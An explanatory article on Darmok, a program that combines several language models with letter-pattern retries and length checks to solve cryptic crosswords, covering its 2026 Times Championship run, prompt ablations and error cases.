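A puzzle's difficulty seems to depend much more on its culture. Of the eight communities with the lowest scores in *CulturalRiddles*, seven have a crossword, and all seven are among the 13 hardest puzzles with the plain prompt. They include Swahili in Kenya, Yoruba in Nigeria and Lumasaba in Uganda. *CulturalRiddles* also translated the riddles from five of the hardest communities into English, and the accuracy of five models rose from 22.1% to 32.4%. The same models averaged about 69% in communities with widely used languages. Most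 of the difficulty therefore remained in English, where the models had no trouble with the script. A stated length can help a model choose between two names for a drink, but it is little help when the model has never come across the local dish or singer that is the answer.

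## Letter patterns and length checks at the 2026 Times Crossword Championship

Saxton-Knight and colleagues put lengths and correct letters in their prompts, but the models could still ignore them. Darmok is a crossword program by Chatterjee, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. It gets its letters from its own earlier answers and uses ordinary code to reject any answer of the wrong length. On October 10, 2026, it ran alongside the human competitors at the *Times* Crossword Championship in London, outside the official standings, and solved all 210 clues in the seven puzzles.

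The championship ranks any grid with a wrong or empty square below every perfect grid, no matter how fast the solver was. If its errors are independent, a solver that gets each clue right 97% of the time has a 40% chance of completing a 30-clue grid without an error (0.97^30 = 0.40). Darmok finished the final in 6 minutes 52 seconds. Liam Hughes, the human champion, took 10 minutes 5 seconds. The fastest human finalist, Chloe Hutton, took 8 minutes 9 seconds but had one clue wrong. A year earlier, according to the puzzle blog PuzzCulture, Darmok had given up in the semi-final with one clue unsolved.

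### Asking again with the letters found so far

Darmok sends each clue in its own prompt to reasoning models from three companies: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It then selects which of their answers to write into the grid.

1. In the first round, Gemini and Claude get every clue with its direction and enumeration. Darmok has no letters yet, so the pattern for a six-letter answer is just `??????`.
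2. Code strips spaces and punctuation from each answer, counts the letters, and rejects the answer if the count is wrong. It also rejects answers that the model itself rated below a set level of confidence, which is 85 out of 100 for Claude and 50 for the other two.
3. Darmok scores the remaining answers and writes the accepted ones into the grid.
4. All three models get the open clues again, now with a pattern such as `P?U?E?I?E` that shows the letters from accepted crossing answers. If between 1 and 100 dictionary entries fit the pattern, the prompt lists them as suggestions.
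5. Darmok repeats the last three steps for up to three rounds. Two further kinds of retry deal with whatever is left, one of them using a list of past *Times* answers.

An answer needs two points to enter the grid. Any answer from Gemini starts with two, and so does an answer that two models agree on. A lone answer from Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol starts with one and needs support from a crossing answer that Darmok accepted in an earlier round. For example, the clue "Make poor value bandages more expensive in A&E (9)" leads to PAUPERIZE. If only Claude proposes it, Darmok holds it back until the crossing answer TAPE-RECORD has supplied its first letter, P. When two answers conflict at a crossing, Darmok removes the one with the lower score, or both if they tie. After each round, Darmok clears the grid and rebuilds it from the accepted answers.

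In the 43 days of daily *Times* puzzles before the championship, Darmok got 1,259 of 1,261 clues right. It found 944 of the answers in the first round, without any letters, and 306 in the rounds with letter patterns.

Chatterjee also switched off the retries that use crossing letters on a test set of 463 clues, and the number of correct answers fell from 461 to 448. The loss would probably have been greater if Darmok didn't also have GPT-6 Astra solve the whole puzzle in the background. Darmok uses Astra's answers to fill gaps, and it took 31 of them in this test.

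### What the prompt asks for and what the code enforces

The prompt's closing paragraph also covers length, with an explanation of notations such as (3,4) and (3-4) and instructions to match the enumeration and confirm the letter count before replying. These instructions may make an answer of the right length more likely, but the code keeps wrong-length answers out of the grid whatever the model writes. The code also rules out conflicting letters, because Darmok builds each grid only from answers that agree where they cross.

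Neither guarantee produces a correct answer. The code leaves the clue open after a reply like ASIMOV and passes a reply like WELLS to the scoring step. Only another attempt can fill the blank, and the letter pattern makes that attempt more likely to succeed.

The length check is also looser than the enumeration, because it counts only the total number of letters. One clue in the test set, "Scales one of these when going over rising ground (3,5)", has the answer AIR SIGNS. In some runs no model found it, and Darmok fell back on a dictionary search that does not use the clue. The search filled the pattern `A?R?I?N?` with ARRAIGNS, which has eight letters and fits every crossing but is one word instead of two. Checking each word's length would have ruled it out.

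The dictionary search filled in answers to four clues in the 43 days of daily puzzles. Three were right, and the fourth was TOWELINGS where the correct answer was TOW-PLANES. Under championship rules, a wrong guess is no worse than a blank square, since either one spoils the grid.

### Solve rates with one to six known letters

Chatterjee used the same 463 clues, from 16 puzzles published between July 2025 and March 2026, to measure how the solve rate depends on known letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each answered every clue once, for a total of 1,389 calls. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 are older than the Claude and GPT models that Darmok used at the championship. The known letters were the ones Darmok had when it returned to a clue, so they were in positions where crossing letters actually occur.

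| Known letters | Clues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| 1 | 32 | 56.3% | 31.3% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 131 | 74.8% | 58.8% | 56.5% |
| 3 | 156 | 93.6% | 91.7% | 81.4% |
| 4 | 77 | 97.4% | 96.1% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 47 | 97.9% | 91.5% | 83.0% |
| 6 or more | 11 | 90.9% | 100% | 81.8% |

The nine clues without known letters had short answers and are too few to support firm conclusions. Every model improved sharply as the number of known letters rose from one to three, and only slightly beyond that. At least one of the three models solved 98.1% of the clues with three known letters and all 135 clues with four or more.

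Chatterjee summarizes the result as a jump of 33 to 50 points at three or more known letters, but those figures come from a different grouping of the clues, by how many dictionary entries fitted the pattern.

| Group | Clues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 entries fit, no list in the prompt | 143 | 63.6% | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| At most 100 entries fit, pattern and list in the prompt | 320 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 84.7% |
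| Difference in points | | 33.0 | 50.3 | 37.1 |

Dividing the clues by the number of revealed letters gives a smaller jump. Gemini scored 24 points higher on clues with three or more revealed letters than on clues with fewer, Claude 38 points higher and GPT-5 28. Between two letters and three, their scores rise by 19, 33 and 25 points respectively.

Even these smaller figures can't isolate the effect of the letters, because the models tend to receive the list of candidates when the third letter is revealed. By the rough formula for revealed letters, about 130 eight-letter words fit two known letters and nine fit three, so the limit of 100 entries falls between the two. The first group also seems to have received no pattern, since Chatterjee describes those clues as "cold" and "unconstrained". If so, the models never saw many of the single letters and pairs counted in the first table. The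 groups also contain different clues, and Chatterjee cautions that this was not a randomized comparison.

Better evidence comes from clues that the models tried twice. Of 71 clues that the models missed in the first round, they solved 63 (89%) when they tried again with crossing letters. A second attempt alone would solve some clues, but probably far fewer. In a separate test, Chatterjee ran an identical prompt twice without letters, and the second run solved 28 of the 136 clues that Gemini had missed (21%) and 32 of the 95 that Claude had missed (34%). The letters and lists together therefore seem to account for most of the improvement.

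Leaked letters alone are also unlikely to explain the scores. When 41% to 55% of an answer's letters were known, the three models solved 78% to 90% of the clues. With half the letters, the 2025 word-list search solved 52% to 62% of a different set of cryptic clues.

A list of suggestions can also make answers worse. On 307 clues answered correctly in the first round, the models repeated the correct answer only 88% to 95% of the time when they tried again with a list. Darmok therefore retries only the clues that are still open.

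### Seven versions of the prompt

Darmok's full prompt gives a paragraph of advice on cryptic clues, then asks the model to state the definition, classify and explain the wordplay, draft an answer, rate its confidence with a reason, and give a final answer, which may differ from the draft. Chatterjee tested whether any of this helped by removing or moving parts of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each answered the 463 clues with seven versions of the prompt, for a total of 6,482 scored calls. None of the prompts contained letters from crossing answers. Gemini had 90 seconds for each clue and Claude had 150.

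One of the seven versions repeated the full prompt, which shows how much the scores vary by chance. The table gives the share of all clues solved and the share of usable replies that were right. The Claude figures include replies whose formatting mistakes a program could repair.

| Prompt | Gemini: all clues | Gemini: usable replies | Claude: all clues | Claude: usable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
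| Full | 70.6% | 98.5% | 82.3% | 94.8% |
| Full, repeated | 70.2% | 98.2% | 80.6% | 94.7% |
| Answer before explanation, no draft | 71.3% | 94.6% | 83.4% | 95.8% |
| No draft or revision | 72.6% | 97.7% | 80.3% | 95.6% |
| No definition or type of wordplay | 71.3% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 95.3% |
| No solving advice | 69.8% | 98.8% | 82.3% | 93.6% |
| Answer and confidence only | 74.9% | 90.1% | 82.7% | 93.0% |

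Moving the answer to the front or dropping the revision, the classification or the advice made no difference that Chatterjee could distinguish from chance, though effects of a point or two remain possible. Both models reason at length before they reply, so they have probably finished solving the clue before they fill in the fields. The result also fits the 2024 tests in which a fuller prompt did not change the length errors of LLaMA 2 and Mistral. None of the seven versions included solved clues, so the test does not show whether worked examples still help models of this kind.

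Claude's score fell by 4.75 points in the version without the fields for the definition and the type of wordplay, but only because of punctuation errors. Claude wrote 30 replies with a stray comma or a missing bracket, and the scoring program discarded them. Like "Verne, the French author", 29 of these replies contained the right answer but did not follow the instructions. The loss disappeared once a program repaired the punctuation.

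With the shortest prompt, which asked only for an answer and a confidence rating, both models finished within the time limit more often.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No usable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, full | 327 | 5 | 131 |
| Gemini, answer and confidence only | 347 | 38 | 78 |
| Claude, full | 381 | 21 | 61 |
| Claude, answer and confidence only | 383 | 29 | 51 |

Gemini gave 53 more answers with the short prompt, 20 more right ones and 33 more wrong ones. Chatterjee concludes that having to explain the wordplay reduces guessing. A model that can't justify an answer keeps searching until its time runs out.

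That is plausible, but the short prompt also left out the closing paragraph on length. No version of the prompt removed the explanation but kept that paragraph, so some of the extra wrong answers may have had the wrong number of letters. The missing advice is a less likely cause, since removing it alone did no harm.

The short prompt was at least as good for getting as many right answers as possible from a single try. Darmok needs the full prompt because it can retry a blank in the next round, while a wrong answer may put false letters into the grid. Asking for a confidence rating does not seem to affect the answers. In a further test of 2,778 calls, removing that request left 98.4% of Gemini's answers and 95.9% of Claude's unchanged, among clues that the models finished both times.

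### How many replies had the wrong length?

Chatterjee publishes no count of wrong-length replies, although Darmok's code checks the length of every answer. The accuracy figures set an upper limit on that count, since an answer of the wrong length can't be right. With the full prompt, at most 5 of Gemini's 332 usable replies (1.5%) and 21 of Claude's 402 (5.2%) had the wrong length. With the short prompt, the limits are 9.9% for Gemini and 7.0% for Claude.

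GPT-4 Turbo's length error rate on cryptic clues in 2024 was 26.2%. This comparison favors the newer models, because they ran out of time on many of the clues where they might otherwise have guessed. Even so, all four limits are well below GPT-4 Turbo's rate.

Most of the wrong answers that Chatterjee quotes fit the enumeration, so a length check can't catch them. In the championship final, when the answer was MATES RATES (5,5), Claude proposed FIRST NAMES and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed MATES AGAIN. For AIRED, the two models proposed ALERT and TIRED, and for SNEAKING they proposed HANGOVER and ELONGATE.

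Darmok's other filters kept them out of the grid. Claude had rated FIRST NAMES at 78 and ALERT and HANGOVER at 82, all below its threshold of 85. No crossing answers supported the ones from GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude's ratings were useful in the daily puzzles too, where 99.5% of the answers it rated 90 or higher were right, compared with 48.4% of those it rated in the seventies. Gemini rated nearly everything above 90, so a threshold removed few of its wrong answers.

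### False letters from REPOSITED

An early version of Darmok wrote answers into the grid as soon as they arrived. On June 16, 2026, both of its main models answered "Ropes tied tight and put down again (9)" with REPOSITED. "Tight" is the anagram indicator, and the letters of "ropes tied" do make REPOSITED, but the correct answer is REDEPOSIT. Both words have nine letters, so the length check did not catch the error.

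The crossing squares were the first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth. REPOSITED gave the pattern `R?P?S?T?D`, while the correct answer would have given `R?D?P?S?T`, so four of the five crossing letters were wrong. A wrong letter in a pattern rules out the right answer to the crossing clue and may push a model towards a wrong one.

In this puzzle, better-supported crossing answers later corrected the five shared squares. The program left the other four unchanged, which produced the non-word REDOPISET, and still recorded the clue as solved.

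The championship version waits for all the replies in a round and removes whole words instead of single letters, so a clue like this one reopens with the corrected pattern. Chatterjee replayed the recorded answers from 135 puzzles under both sets of rules. The new rules raised the number of correct clues from 3,804 to 3,838 and cut wrong ones from 10 to 4.

Wrong letters can still enter the grid when two models make the same mistake, because an answer goes in if two models agree on it. Two models gave the woodworking term RABBETS instead of RABBITY, one of the two errors left in the 463-clue test. The other error was TOMB instead of TAME, both of which fit the pattern `T?M?`.

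### Squares that no other answer crosses

Some errors remain even when every crossing letter is correct. One *Mephisto* clue reads "Spice mix of old — not a word about it locally (8)". The answer is CARDAMUM, made from CARD, an old verb for "mix", and A-MUM, a Scots word for "silent". The models gave the everyday spelling, CARDAMOM. The spellings have the same length and differ only in the seventh letter, which no other answer crosses. A word list containing both would not settle the choice.

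Darmok got 350 of 360 *Mephisto* clues right, left six blank and got four wrong. Three of the four wrong answers were alternative spellings of this kind. In one of these, the correct answer was RIEVE, but the wordplay could also lead to the models' answer, REIVE.

The pattern `P?U?E?I?E` has the same weakness, since it fits both PAUPERISE and PAUPERIZE. Only PAUPERIZE fits the clue, because the wordplay requires PRIZE, meaning "value", and in British spelling PRISE means "lever". In one test run Claude treated PRISE as another spelling of PRIZE, and Darmok entered PAUPERISE.

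People also make this kind of mistake. In the 2026 final, three of the five human finalists got "Wolf trap missing its lowest crosspiece? (5)" wrong. PuzzCulture explains that the crossing answers gave `S_A_F`, which fits both SCARF and SNARF, and that both words can mean "wolf" (eat greedily). A trap is a SNARE, and removing the lowest bar of the E turns it into an F, so the answer is SNARF. All three of Darmok's clue-by-clue models answered it correctly.

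Only the wordplay can settle such cases, and checking wordplay by program is much harder than counting letters. Chatterjee looked at the evaluation code for Andrews and Witteveen's wordplay checker and found that, on one set of 200 clues, choosing the candidate with the most successful proofs (short programs that spell out the wordplay) solved 14.0%. Choosing the candidate that the model had proposed most often solved 28.0%, the same as the full system, which falls back on that candidate when no proof succeeds. On the second set, the proofs raised the score from 25.5% to 32.5%.

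Chatterjee then tried the checker on five candidate answers, with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writing the proofs. It rejected all five, including the two correct ones. One of the three wrong answers was LORD PALMERSTON, which has 14 letters, for a clue marked (15) whose correct answer is CHAMBERLAINSHIP. The checker does not receive the enumeration, so Gemini made three attempts to prove an answer that a letter count would have ruled out.

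### Whole puzzles in a single prompt

After the championship, Chatterjee tested six models on the seven puzzles, giving each model every puzzle three times without clue-by-clue retries. GPT-6 Astra produced perfect grids in all 21 attempts.

| Model | Perfect grids (of 21) | Clues right (of 630) | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 630 | none |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | 570 | safety filter stopped two runs |
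| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 509 | four runs returned nothing |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 450 | six runs reached the token limit |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 471 | six runs cut off while repeating themselves |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 488 | 89 wrong answers, 53 blanks |

The top four models made only one mistake between them in the runs that returned a grid. Almost all the other clues they missed were in runs that returned nothing. With a higher token limit, Gemini 4 Argon solved 268 of 270 clues in nine runs on the three hardest puzzles. Both misses were on the same clue. Its working correctly replaced the S of CONTEST with an X, but both times it still answered CONTEST instead of CONTEXT.

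GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 4 minutes 32 seconds per puzzle. During the live final, its background run had all 30 answers after 5 minutes 38 seconds, 74 seconds before Darmok finished. On these puzzles, asking clue by clue and checking each answer did not improve the strongest model's accuracy and took extra time.

The process helps a weaker model much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77% of the clues right when given whole championship puzzles in one prompt. As the only clue-by-clue model in Darmok, it got 461 of 463 right on the test set, with GPT-6 Astra supplying seven answers. The gap is large, though the two results come from different puzzles. Chatterjee suggests that the strongest models now do something similar in their own reasoning, using letters from one answer to find the next.

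Using several models also gave Darmok a backup when one failed. Google's service slowed sharply at the start of the final, and Gemini ran out of time on 23 of the 30 clues in the first round. Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol supplied 13 of the final answers without Gemini, and GPT-6 Astra another four. Darmok accepted those four only because they had the right length and matched the letters already in the grid.

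GPT-6 Astra's perfect record covers only seven puzzles. If those were a random sample, a true failure rate as high as 35% per puzzle would be compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. Only 3 of its 20 runs on *Mephisto* puzzles returned a grid before the clue-by-clue models finished. Three others ended in errors, and Darmok stopped the remaining 14 after 10 to 18 minutes, so nobody knows how many of those GPT-6 Astra would have solved.
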